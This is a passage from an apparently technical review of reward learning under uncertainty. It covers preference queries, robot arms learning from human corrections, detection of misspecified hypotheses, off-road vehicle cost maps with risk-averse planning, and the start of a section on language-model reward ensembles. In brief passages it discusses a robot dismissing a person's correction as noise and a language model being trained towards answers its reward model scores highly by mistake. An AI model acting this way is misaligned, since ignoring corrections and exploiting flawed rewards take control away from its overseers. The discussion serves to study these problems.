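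Their method, PreferenceEKF, draws many reward networks from this posterior and picks the question $Q$ whose answer $y$ should be most informative:

$$I = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid \theta, Q)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. The formula separates ignorance from noise in people's answers. In the first section's example, where the average prediction is 0.5, $I$ is 0 if every network gives 0.5 and about 0.71 bits if half give 0.95 and half give 0.05.

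On two sets of control tasks, Zhou and Biyik found that PreferenceEKF learned at least as much per question as four other methods. It was also at least as well calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies at least as closely. It was much faster, and policies trained on its rewards were competitive. These tests don't measure how often an agent takes a harmful action.

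*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also aims to reduce the number of questions. It estimates uncertainty with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best estimate and takes less computation than an ensemble. Bajgar and colleagues hope their faster inference will make robust policies possible, but leave those to future work.

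*UBP2* (2026) uses uncertainty to make an agent explore more. While people are still answering questions, its planner favours actions with a high predicted return and high uncertainty, because the agent learns most from trying them. Once the budget for questions runs out, the agent stops planning with uncertainty and follows the policy it has learned.

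## Robot arms corrected by people

People can also teach a robot by moving its arm, instead of ranking recordings or answering questions. If the arm carries a cup of coffee too close to a laptop, the robot's owner can take hold of the arm and push it away. The push takes a second or two, but it is ambiguous because it usually changes the height and angle of the robot's hand as well as its distance from the laptop.

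### From a push to a weight

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, consider an arm that doesn't know whether its owner minds coffee passing over a laptop or across a table. As in Lavaland, a route $\xi$ with feature counts $\phi(\xi)$ scores $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The usual method compares the owner's corrected route $\xi_h$ with the robot's own route $\xi_r$:

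$$w' = w + \alpha\,[\phi(\xi_h) - \phi(\xi_r)]$$

The robot raises the weight of each feature that the push increased and lowers the weight of each feature that it decreased. The learning rate $\alpha$ scales these changes. If a push away from the laptop also moves the hand away from the table, the robot learns to avoid both the laptop and the table, and it doesn't keep track of which weight it has better evidence for.

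Losey and O'Malley replace $\alpha$ with the gain $K$ of a Kalman filter, the tracking method that Zhou and Biyik later applied to neural-network rewards. The filter keeps a best estimate of the weights and a covariance $P$, which measures how unsure the robot is about them. For a single weight, and an owner whose wishes don't change, the formulas are

$$K = \frac{PH}{H^2P + N}, \qquad P' = (1 - KH)\,P$$

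where $N$ is the noise in people's corrections and $H$ is how much the feature count of the best route changes with the weight. If $P$, $H$ and $N$ all start at 1, the first correction moves the estimate by half the difference in feature counts and halves $P$. If $H$ and $N$ stay the same, $P$ is down to 0.1 after nine corrections.

While the owner is still teaching, the robot can pick starting positions, or layouts in a simulator, where a correction would reduce $P$ the most. After teaching ends, $P$ determines how cautiously the robot acts. The robot starts with its best estimate and adds and subtracts one standard deviation along each dimension, which gives $2k+1$ candidates for $k$ features. A risk-neutral robot plans with the best estimate, a risk-seeking one with the most favourable candidate, and a risk-averse one with the least favourable, a rule adapted from inverse reward design.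 If the arm is sure about the laptop but not about the table, the risk-averse version tends to avoid the table, while the risk-seeking version tends to cross more of it.

Finding the best worst-case route is hard for an arm with many joints, so Losey and O'Malley use an approximation. The robot finds the best route for each candidate separately, then follows the one with the lowest score. This can undo the caution that worst-case planning is meant to provide. Suppose the robot estimates that passing over the laptop is worth 0.1 and passing over the table 0.2, each give or take 1. Under one candidate, the laptop is worth −0.9 and the table 0.2, so the best route crosses only the table and scores 0.2. Under another, the laptop is worth 0.1 and the table −0.8, so the best route crosses only the laptop and scores 0.1. The robot picks the route with the lower score and carries the coffee over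 the laptop, which scores −0.9 under the first candidate. A true worst-case planner would avoid both and never score below 0.

All the results come from simulation. The simulated owner moved only the point on each route that was furthest from where it should be, so the corrections were biased in a way the Kalman filter doesn't account for. Over 100 runs in 48 possible layouts, the filter still brought the weights closer to the true ones and lost less reward than the usual method. Choosing the layouts helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one weight. Losey and O'Malley illustrate the three attitudes to risk with drawings of routes but don't score them.

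### Spilled coffee

Neither $K$ nor $P'$ depends on what the owner does, so the robot can calculate in advance what its uncertainty will be after a correction. This is convenient for choosing layouts, but it also means that no correction, however strange, can increase the robot's uncertainty.

Suppose the robot's reward model has only two features, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The robot is holding the cup at a slant, and coffee is dripping out. The owner twists the robot's wrist to level the cup and also pushes its hand slightly lower, without changing its distance from the laptop. The robot assigns a probability of one half to each of two candidate rewards. The corrected route is worth 2 points more than the original under "stay near the table" and the same as the original under "stay away from the laptop".

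The numbers are the same as in the first section's example with two video clips, so the probability of "stay near the table" rises to about 0.9 after four corrections, 0.97 after six, and more than 0.99 after ten. The robot carries the cup lower and lower, still at a slant, and the owner keeps correcting it.

The robot is now nearly certain of a wrong reward function. Its hypothesis space is misspecified, as in the planted bed example in the first section, because both candidates give a slanted cup the same score as a level one. Unlike in that example, every push from the owner provides evidence about the missing feature, the cup's tilt, but the robot attributes that evidence to a different feature.

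### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give the robot a way to notice this. They assume that people don't waste effort. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned route in the direction of the push and calculates the new feature values. It then works out the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have produced the same values, and compares it with the actual push $u$:

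$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on human effort in the model. $\hat\beta$ estimates the person's reliability, which is $\beta$ in the first section, separately for each correction. Most methods instead fix $\beta$ in advance. A low estimate means the push would be a very inefficient way to change any feature the robot represents, so the person probably wanted something else.

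In the coffee example, let $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, and suppose that only downward force changes the distance to the table:

| What the owner does | Downward force | Other force | Effort | Least effort for the same height | $\hat\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the hand down to lower the cup | 1 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 1 | 25 |
| Twists the wrist to level the cup | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Presses on the raised side to level the cup | 3 | 0.3 | 9.09 | 9 | 11 |

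The robot detects that it can't explain the twist, but it misses the third case because pressing on the raised side is also an efficient way to lower the hand.

The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that one of its features explains the push. For this it relies on recorded pushes from people whose aims the researchers knew. It then learns in proportion:

$$w' = w + \alpha\,p\,[\phi(\xi_h) - \phi(\xi_r)]$$

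With $p = 1$ this is the usual method, and with $p = 0$ the robot learns nothing. If $p$ is 0.05 for each twist of the wrist, ten twists change the weight on table distance half as much as one ordinary correction would. This protects the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the coffee continues to drip because the robot still hasn't learned what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues say that a robot should ideally also identify the missing feature and add it to its model.

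Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extend the idea to full demonstrations, where the robot has time for a more complete calculation. It gives a probability to every combination of weights and $\beta$:

$$P(w,\beta \mid \xi) \propto \frac{e^{\beta w^\top\phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta w^\top\phi(\xi')}}\,P(w,\beta)$$

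They used 19 sets of weights, nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 alternative routes $\xi'$ for the sum. At $\beta = 0$, every route would have a probability of about 1 in 1,500 whatever the weights. A candidate with a high $\beta$ therefore gains probability only if it explains the demonstration better than random choice does. If no high-$\beta$ candidate does, the probability moves to the lowest values of $\beta$ and spreads evenly over the sets of weights.

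When every candidate's most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold, the robot could stop and ask what the person means. Bobu and colleagues suggest this for a person and a robot handling an object together. For a robot doing its own task close to someone, they suggest that discarding the input and carrying on may be appropriate. That seems risky, because the robot would dismiss a push as noise in just those cases where the person may have information that it lacks. Carey's faulty robot similarly treats an order to stop as a human mistake. Stopping to ask takes time but leaves the person in control.

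### What happened with real people

Twelve people guided a seven-jointed JACO arm, which held a cup, from a shelf to a table on the other side of a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues gave the participants different goals and then examined the robot's beliefs:

| Goal | Did the robot have this feature? | What it inferred |
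|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every candidate |
| The same, from another starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop", with high confidence, from some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | Little from one demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

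In the third case, some of the routes that protected people's clothes also stayed clear of the laptop. Avoiding the laptop therefore explained those routes well, but it was the wrong explanation, as in the last row of the table about coffee. The other participants took a shorter route past the laptop, and the robot had low confidence in what it learned from their demonstrations. With all 12 combined, the robot was less confident than in the first case but still favoured the laptop explanation. More demonstrations help here only if they differ enough for the robot to distinguish protecting clothes from avoiding the laptop.

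The last case is the reverse. The robot's formula adds up the distance to the table at every point along the route, so the ideal is to drop the hand to the table at once and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like noise. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. They also expect detection to get harder as the hypothesis space grows, because a flexible enough model usually contains some reward that explains any single demonstration.

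For corrections, 12 other people each pushed the arm once per run to change its height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. Bobu and colleagues then calculated $\hat\beta$ as if the robot had known different sets of features. $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person meant to change (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to change a feature the robot didn't know also noticeably changed the features it did know, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things that nobody intended.

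A final group of 12 people corrected the arm while it was learning. The arm carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks it lacked the feature that people had to correct. Each participant tried the usual method and the new one without knowing which was which. When the robot lacked the feature, the new method led to significantly lower regret, measured as the difference in features between the ideal route and the actual one (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, regret did not detectably differ between the methods (p = 0.9991).

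In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or on understanding what they wanted, which makes sense for a method that only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing. This is Grade 2 evidence, and the comparison isolates the cause well because the two robots differed only in how they learned from a push. It is less clear how the method would handle a feature that nobody foresaw, because the pushes used to calibrate $p$ already included corrections to the cup's height and angle, which people also had to correct in the final study.

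### When the robot thinks it has seen enough

A robot could also use its posterior to tell people when to stop teaching. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the regret of a policy $\pi$ on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is a random one:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,R) = \frac{V^*(R) - V^\pi(R)}{V^*(R) - V^{\text{rand}}(R)}$$

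After each demonstration, the robot calculates this regret for many rewards sampled from its posterior and finds the 95th percentile. This percentile is a value at risk, applied to regret instead of return. The robot reports that it has enough demonstrations once the percentile is below a threshold the user chooses, such as 0.3. Because a limited sample could understate the risk, the robot uses a slightly higher value than the sample's percentile.

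Trinh and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules in four simulated worlds. One rule, which stops when the policy no longer changes, often stopped too early. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy matches them. It was about as accurate overall as the new method, but in a grid world and a driving task the new method needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations and was nearly always right about whether it had enough. The researchers calculated that an older theoretical guarantee would require about 1.6 million demonstrations to bring regret down to 0.1 in a grid world. When they added mistakes to the demonstrations, the new method falsely declared that it had enough in less than 5% of cases until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

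Eleven people then taught simulated agents through a web page. The new method ended the teaching after they had demonstrated an action in 22% of the states in the grid world and 25% in the driving task, compared with 45% to 69% for the other stopping rules. Participants rated the new method's policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, not significantly better than those from the other rules.

The method assumes that the robot and the person share the same features. In the coffee example, "stay near the table" reaches a probability of 0.97 after six corrections. The optimal policy for that candidate has no regret under at least 95% of the posterior, so the robot would report that it needs no more teaching even though the cup was still dripping. This kind of bound is informative only after a check such as $\hat\beta$ has confirmed that at least one candidate fits.

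### People who dislike risk

The robot's model of the person can also be wrong when every feature is present. Researchers who use the Bradley-Terry formula usually assume that people judge an uncertain action by its average outcome. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares that assumption with cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people give too much weight to rare events and feel losses more strongly than gains.

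With the standard parameters for that theory, a person treats a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 6% and weighs the loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. If a robot that assumes people are risk-neutral sees someone avoid a 1% chance of a collision, it can explain the choice only by concluding that collisions are about 13 times as bad as the person thinks. That penalty is far too large when a collision is more likely, and at a 50% chance it overstates the person's aversion about sixfold. A risk-averse planner that used this reward would add its own caution to the exaggerated penalty.

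Tung and colleagues have so far tested this only with simulated users, who chose between actions of a robot moving among pedestrians, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers simulated 50 possible outcomes for each action. When the users were risk-sensitive, a learner that modelled their attitude to risk had much lower regret on new scenes than a risk-neutral learner, whose regret stayed higher as the data grew. When the users were risk-neutral, the risk-neutral learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate. Success in the risk-sensitive case meant matching the user's risk-sensitive choice, so the test doesn't show whether a robot should copy people's exaggerated fear of rare events.

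A robot can also be cautious about chance events while treating its reward function as correct. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on a wheeled base with a setting that users can adjust from risk-averse to risk-seeking while the robot runs. In 800 attempts at a difficult pick-up, cautious settings improved the average of the worst 20% of returns. Risk-seeking settings had a higher average return because the robot grasped the cube sooner. The risk-sensitive behaviour deteriorated at the extreme settings.

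The setting covers only aleatoric uncertainty, such as an obstacle that moves at random. Groom and colleagues list the lack of epistemic uncertainty as a limitation, along with simple scenes, no hardware tests, and a hand-written reward that may misdescribe the task. If the reward doesn't penalize tilting, for example, a robot could be very careful not to drop a cup and still carry it at a slant.

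### Generalising from intent

In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) try to supply the missing concept instead of having the robot learn less. In their example, a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, and the robot learns to avoid laptops, although the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage. GIFT gives a language model the person's demonstrations, along with ordinary routes through the same scenes, and prompts it to infer the intention that explains the difference. When the robot meets a new object, GIFT uses the language model to check whether the object plays the same role as a familiar one under that intention. If it does, the robot scores it with the reward it has already learned. GIFT could therefore treat an unfamiliar tablet computer as another laptop, whereas a risk-averse planner would avoid it.

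In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, Amin and colleagues measured how often the reward was higher for whichever of two routes the person would prefer. GIFT improved on the next-best method by 7% in the two simpler tasks and 20% in the two harder ones, which were packing a bag and storing things in a drawer. On a physical Franka arm, it correctly favoured modelling clay when the person was packing art supplies, and a phone when the person was storing valuables.

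If GIFT guessed the intention wrong, it would repeat the error with every new object that seemed to fit. Amin and colleagues note that the language model sometimes describes an intention too broadly or too narrowly, and that GIFT neither calibrates its confidence nor abstains when unsure. To reduce noise in the simulated tests, the researchers ran the matching step ten times and kept the most common answer. Agreement among the runs is a rough measure of uncertainty. If six runs match an object to the laptop and four don't, GIFT treats the result the same as ten out of ten, although the robot could ask the owner instead.

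## A full-size off-road vehicle

A vehicle that drives itself across rough country has to judge the ground ahead without human correction. Engineers usually give it a cost map, an overhead grid in which each cell has a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. Cost is negative reward, so the planner looks for the route with the lowest total cost. Good rules for setting these costs are hard to write, because tall grass may be harmless while a rock of the same height is not. With inverse reinforcement learning, the vehicle can infer the costs from human driving instead. It can then raise the cost of ground it knows little about.

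### Mud in a simulated village

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) tried this with a simulated ground robot. A person steered it through a part of a village without mud, staying almost entirely on asphalt to show that roads were better than grass. The robot then had to navigate three test areas that contained mud.

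Its reward is a weighted sum of indicators for grass, mud and asphalt, and each weight can be −2, −1, 0 or 1. That makes 64 candidate rewards, few enough to calculate the posterior directly. For each terrain $i$, Ellis and colleagues measured how evenly the posterior spreads over the set $W$ of four possible weights:

$$H(w_i) = -\frac{1}{\log_2 |W|}\sum_{k \in W} p_i(k)\log_2 p_i(k)$$

$H$ is 0 if the robot is certain of the weight and 1 if all four values are equally likely. When $H$ reaches a threshold of $1-\epsilon$, the robot uses the lowest weight, −2. Otherwise it uses the posterior mean. The robot uses the chosen weights to turn a terrain map into a cost map, which an ordinary planner can use to plan a route.

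The researchers compared two priors with a standard method that finds a single best set of weights. The uniform prior treats almost all the candidates as equally likely, while the Dirichlet prior lets a designer state in advance which terrains are preferable. Each figure is an average over five runs:

| Test | Measure | Uniform prior | Dirichlet prior | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time in mud | 21% | 6% | 31% |
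| 1 | Path length | 336 | 343 | 327 |
| 2 | Time in mud | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 2 | Path length | 436 | 431 | 267 |
| 3 | Time in mud | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | Path length | 455 | 493 | 465 |

With either prior, the robot avoided mud completely in two of the three tests. In the second test, this made its route more than 60% longer. In the third, the robot with the uniform prior took a slightly shorter route than the standard robot, which spent most of its time in mud.

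The rule for uncertain terrain did not affect these results. $H$ for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the Dirichlet prior, both below the threshold of 0.99, so the robot never used the lowest weight and always planned with the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot that plans this way behaves as if it had a single reward function and no uncertainty.

The uncertainty-aware robot avoided mud because its mean weight for mud happened to be lower than its mean weight for grass. The four permitted weights average −0.5, and since the demonstrations contained no mud, its mean weight stayed fairly close to that, at −0.687 with the uniform prior, compared with −0.258 for grass. The standard method left mud at its starting value of 0, above its weight for grass (−0.304). A starting value of −0.5 might have been enough to make the standard robot prefer grass to mud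 too. Ellis and colleagues concede this for a similar example with water, but add that it wouldn't solve the general problem of unfamiliar terrain.

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ the rule would have applied, and the robot with the uniform prior would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2. It would then have treated grass, which the driver had avoided, the same as mud, which the driver had never seen. The researchers report these weights but no test drives with them. The simulator supplied correct terrain labels, so the robot could always tell that mud was new.

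### Sixteen cost maps for one vehicle

In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) used a Yamaha Viking all-terrain vehicle modified to drive itself. Its lidar, a laser scanner, measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. Software turns these measurements into a map 80 metres across, divided into half-metre cells. Each cell has 12 features, such as the heights of its lowest and highest points, its slope, its roughness, and whether the laser reached it.

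Sixteen neural networks each turn these features into a cost map. They learned from about an hour of aggressive human driving, including through tall grass and bushes and down steep gravel slopes. In each training step, the program takes 7.5 seconds of this driving and picks one of the networks at random. A planner then finds a route between the same start and end points, using that network's cost map. The program compares how often the planner and the human driver visited each cell $i$, and adjusts the network to change the cell's cost:

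$$\Delta c_i \propto D_i^{\text{planner}} - D_i^{\text{human}}$$

The cost rises where the planner went and the human didn't, and falls where the human went and the planner didn't.

Triest and colleagues found that neural networks could end up with meaningfully different costs, although in theory this kind of learning should settle on one answer. They use the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The vehicle combines the 16 costs for each cell into one using CVaR. At a risk setting of $\nu = 0.9$, it averages the highest 10% of the costs, so one or two of the 16 networks determine the result. At $\nu = 0$ it takes the mean of all 16, and at $\nu = -0.9$ it averages the lowest 10%.

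Suppose 12 networks assign a patch of grass a cost of 1 and the other four assign it 9, while all 16 assign a gravel track a cost of 4. The gravel's cost is then 4 at every setting of $\nu$, but the grass's cost varies. It is 3 at $\nu = 0$ and 1 at $\nu = -0.9$, so the vehicle drives across the grass at both settings. At $\nu = 0.9$ it is 9, so the vehicle stays on the gravel.

As with the per-step rule in Lavaland, the combined map can be more pessimistic than any single network's map, because neighbouring cells can take their high costs from different networks.

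The last stage is trajectory optimisation. Several times a second, the planner simulates 512 ways of steering and accelerating over the next nine seconds, and favours those with the lowest score:

$$J(\tau) = \sum_t C(x_t) + \kappa\,\lVert x_T - x_g\rVert$$

The first term adds up the costs $C$ of the cells along the trajectory $\tau$. The second penalises trajectories that end at a point $x_T$ far from the next waypoint $x_g$, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the terrain costs.

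### Where the 57% comes from

Triest and colleagues first tested how well the planner's routes matched about 15 minutes of human driving that the networks had not seen. They used the modified Hausdorff distance, which is roughly the average gap between two paths. The distance was 3.220 for an occupancy map, which treats tall objects as obstacles, and 44% lower, at 1.794, for the best learned costs. All the learned costs in this comparison were ensemble means, so risk aversion can't explain any of the improvement.

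Neural networks explain little of it either, because an ensemble of simple weighted sums reached 1.847. The cost maps from those weighted sums hardly changed with $\nu$. Sixteen such models make similar predictions about tall grass because they have few adjustable numbers, so the similarity doesn't mean the predictions are more reliable. The spread of an ensemble's predictions therefore depends on the type of model as well as the amount of training data.

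The field test took place on a 1.6 km course near Pittsburgh, with GPS waypoints 50 metres apart. A safety driver took over if the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle or if it passed a waypoint without coming within 4 metres of it:

| Cost map | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy map | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
| Learned, risk-seeking ($\nu = -0.9$) | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
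| Learned, mean ($\nu = 0$) | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Learned, risk-averse ($\nu = 0.9$) | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

The headline 57% reduction is the drop from seven interventions to three, which the vehicle achieved when it planned with the mean. It needed four interventions in both the risk-averse and risk-seeking settings. In the risk-averse setting, it also took a longer route at a lower speed, which added about 11% to the driving time.

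Each row apparently describes a single lap. If the occupancy map and the mean of the learned costs were equally likely to need help, ten interventions would still split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. The evidence for learned costs is somewhat stronger than that, because all three learned-cost settings did better than the occupancy map. But a difference of one intervention between the settings is almost no evidence of whether caution helps or hurts. The totals also combine near-collisions with missed waypoints, and only near-collisions are clearly dangerous.

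The risk setting changed how the vehicle handled grass. With learned costs, it cut a corner over grass about 15 cm high, while with the occupancy map it took a longer route. At a patch about 25 cm high, it went around with the risk-averse setting but drove straight through with the occupancy map and some of the other learned maps. With the risk-seeking setting, it drove through a taller patch to reach a waypoint where using the occupancy map had led to an intervention. Triest and colleagues compare driven routes in detail only for grass. For slopes, the evidence is a set of cost maps in which the relative cost of a slope rises with $\nu$.

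These differences show that the setting affects the route, but the cautious route was better only if the grass hid a hazard, since driving around a harmless patch just wastes time. Triest and colleagues say that choosing the right value of $\nu$ remains an open problem.

### Separating caution from better costs

Risk-averse planning therefore can't account for any of the 57%. Some of it might come from the ensemble, because averaging 16 networks can cancel out individual errors, but the researchers didn't drive with a single network for comparison. The rest presumably comes from learning that a vehicle can drive through some kinds of grass, which a map of obstacle heights can't represent.

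Isolating the effect of caution would require driving the same course with the same 16 networks and planner, changing only $\nu$ from 0 to 0.9. The laps would need to be repeated in random order, because light, weather and tyre tracks change over a day, and the safety driver should not know which setting is active. If caution halved interventions from 3 to 1.5 per lap, about 16 laps with each setting, or a little over four hours of driving, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

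A third condition would show whether the vehicle benefits from raising costs specifically where the networks disagree. Increasing $\nu$ raises the cost of many cells but leaves $\kappa$ unchanged, so reaching the waypoint matters less compared with the terrain, which could make the vehicle more cautious everywhere. The researchers could test for this by raising costs by the same average amount, but without regard to where the networks disagree. If this worked as well as CVaR, the uncertainty estimates would add nothing.

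In simulations for *ProTrav* (2026), a planner that used a probabilistic model of the terrain kept the robot more level than a planner without one. This was still true when the researchers set the penalty for uncertainty to zero, so part of the improvement came from the terrain model rather than from the penalty.

### The same costs with and without caution

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the right comparison by testing the same learned costs with and without CVaR. A full-size all-terrain vehicle drove a snowy 1.4 km course with vegetation and man-made obstacles. The networks had learned from human driving in other recordings at the same site, part of a roughly four-hour dataset covering all four seasons.

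A single network, rather than an ensemble, predicts a probability distribution over possible costs for each cell. The same network also fills in parts of the map that the sensors can't see, a task called inpainting. It learns to do this by comparing its guesses with the more complete map that the vehicle had built by the end of the drive. Inpainting improves the planned routes without any use of uncertainty. On one set of recorded drives, it reduced the gap between planned and human routes from 1.77 to 1.39.

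In the version with CVaR, the risk setting changes during the drive. It becomes more cautious when the vehicle is going fast, and less cautious when it is going slowly and may be stuck. It stayed at its maximum of $\nu = 0.8$ for most of the course and fell to between 0.2 and 0.5 in some areas of denser vegetation. The results were:

| System | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed |
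|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs, mean | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Learned costs with CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost formula, with inpainting | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Small network, no inpainting | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |

CVaR eliminated both collisions and reduced the average speed by 6%. The safety driver had instructions to intervene only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress, so the one remaining intervention was presumably for lack of progress. Getting stuck is a typical result of caution, and here it is much less serious than a collision.

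Caution also prevented one collision. Someone had placed cones on the trail, and the training data contained nothing like them. When the vehicle planned with the mean predicted cost, which was too low, it chose a path through the cones. But the predicted distribution included some high costs, and with CVaR these were enough to make the vehicle go around through the grass. As in Lavaland, an unfamiliar object was in the way and there was a safe detour beside it.

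This Grade 3 evidence supports risk-averse planning more directly than the 2023 drives do, but it is still very limited because each system again appears to have driven the course only once. If collisions were equally likely with and without CVaR, there would be a one in four chance that both collisions happened without it. The hand-designed formula was faster than the CVaR version and needed no more interventions, although its one intervention was for a collision.

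The paper's summary reports a larger effect, with 80% fewer navigation errors from combining inpainting and risk estimation. This figure seems to come from comparing the CVaR version, which had one error, with the small network, which had five (four interventions and one collision). But the collision was also one of the interventions, so it is counted twice. Counting only interventions, the reduction is 75%, from four to one. Only the drop from two interventions to one comes from a comparison in which the learned costs stayed the same.

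Triest and colleagues call their uncertainty estimate rudimentary and suggest that a more principled one might handle unfamiliar terrain better. The training doesn't ensure that a single network will spread its prediction widely for a new object. It did so for the cones, but it could be confidently wrong about a strand of wire or a hole under the snow.

### Repeated trials, and too much caution

Smaller robots are easier to test repeatedly. For *EVORA* (2023), researchers ran a radio-controlled car around an indoor track, with five two-lap runs for each setting. The car could take a shortcut through artificial vegetation or a safer detour. The uncertainty was about traction, meaning how closely the car's movement would match its commands. The reward was the same in every setting.

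The planner simulated each route using the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of possible traction values, so $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary mean and smaller values are more cautious. With the mean, the car turned too late for the shortcut, took longer and was more likely to crash. At $\alpha = 0.8$ it finished every run and had the best time of any method. At $\alpha = 0.6$ it was slower than at 0.8 because it took wider turns into the shortcut.

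Outdoors, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot walked through grass and bushes six times with each setting and did best at $\alpha = 0.9$. A second test kept that setting and compared walks with and without a separate penalty for terrain unlike the training data. Without the penalty, Spot got stuck in the taller vegetation and people had to steer it out. With it, Spot reached its goals faster and needed no help. This comparison isolates the response to epistemic uncertainty and repeats the walk, but it tests uncertainty about the ground rather than about people's wishes.

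In both places, a little caution worked better than a lot, and the simulations for *EVORA* show one reason. When the planner assumed very poor traction, its simulated routes became so short that it couldn't find a way past obstacles, so it succeeded less often.

Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, found that a direct penalty on uncertainty was difficult to tune for a full-size off-road vehicle. At high speed, a vehicle's exact position is always hard to predict, which matters little in an open field but a great deal beside a ditch. They therefore calculate how bad the range of possible movements would be in the vehicle's actual surroundings. They report that the vehicle drove faster and more safely than with their earlier software, which relied on many hand-written speed limits. The uncertainty they model is also about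 the vehicle's motion.

Caution about learned costs can slow a vehicle considerably. For *PATH*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 225 drives from 15 people who remotely steered a ground vehicle over a hillside near Beijing. Their network produces five cost maps and five maps of suitable speeds, then recommends a route and speed to the operator. The boldest setting uses the average of the five costs and the highest of the five speeds, while the most cautious uses the highest cost and the lowest speed. In recorded cases from people whose drives were not used in training, the cautious setting increased the average minimum clearance from obstacles from 0.18 to 0.62 metres and cut the average recommended speed from 1.07 to 0.43 metres per second. Nobody drove the recommended routes, so the study did not test whether the cautious advice prevents accidents.

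The best setting also depended on the operator. A questionnaire classed one operator as conservative and another as aggressive. The cautious routes were on average 0.15 metres from those the conservative operator had driven, and the bold routes were 0.58 metres away. For the aggressive operator, the bold routes were closer, at 0.17 metres, and the cautious routes were 0.61 metres away. These figures come from one person of each type. The five maps were trained on driving by both bold and cautious people, so some of the disagreement between the maps may reflect differences in what people want.

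*Lab2Car* (2024) describes tests of experimental planners in self-driving cars in Las Vegas. On a private track, one planner twice failed to stop for the vehicle ahead, and a person had to take over. After the researchers added a requirement to stay behind that vehicle, the car slowed or stopped successfully in 6 of 8 car-following scenarios and all 9 in which another car cut in. This improvement came from a fixed rule, not from an estimate of uncertainty. The researchers still kept that planner off public roads and used a different one on the Las Vegas Strip, restricted to pick-up and drop-off areas at casinos.

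## Reward-model ensembles in language-model training

The off-road vehicle's software combined 16 cost maps into one before it planned a route. Developers of language models can combine several reward models in a similar way. Errors in a cost map don't change the terrain, but training moves a language model towards the answers that its reward model scores highest, including those that score highly by mistake.

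### From a score to an answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model is usually another language model whose last layer outputs a numerical score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

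The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates $n$ answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x,y_i)$$

Reinforcement learning instead changes the model. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts it in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

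$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

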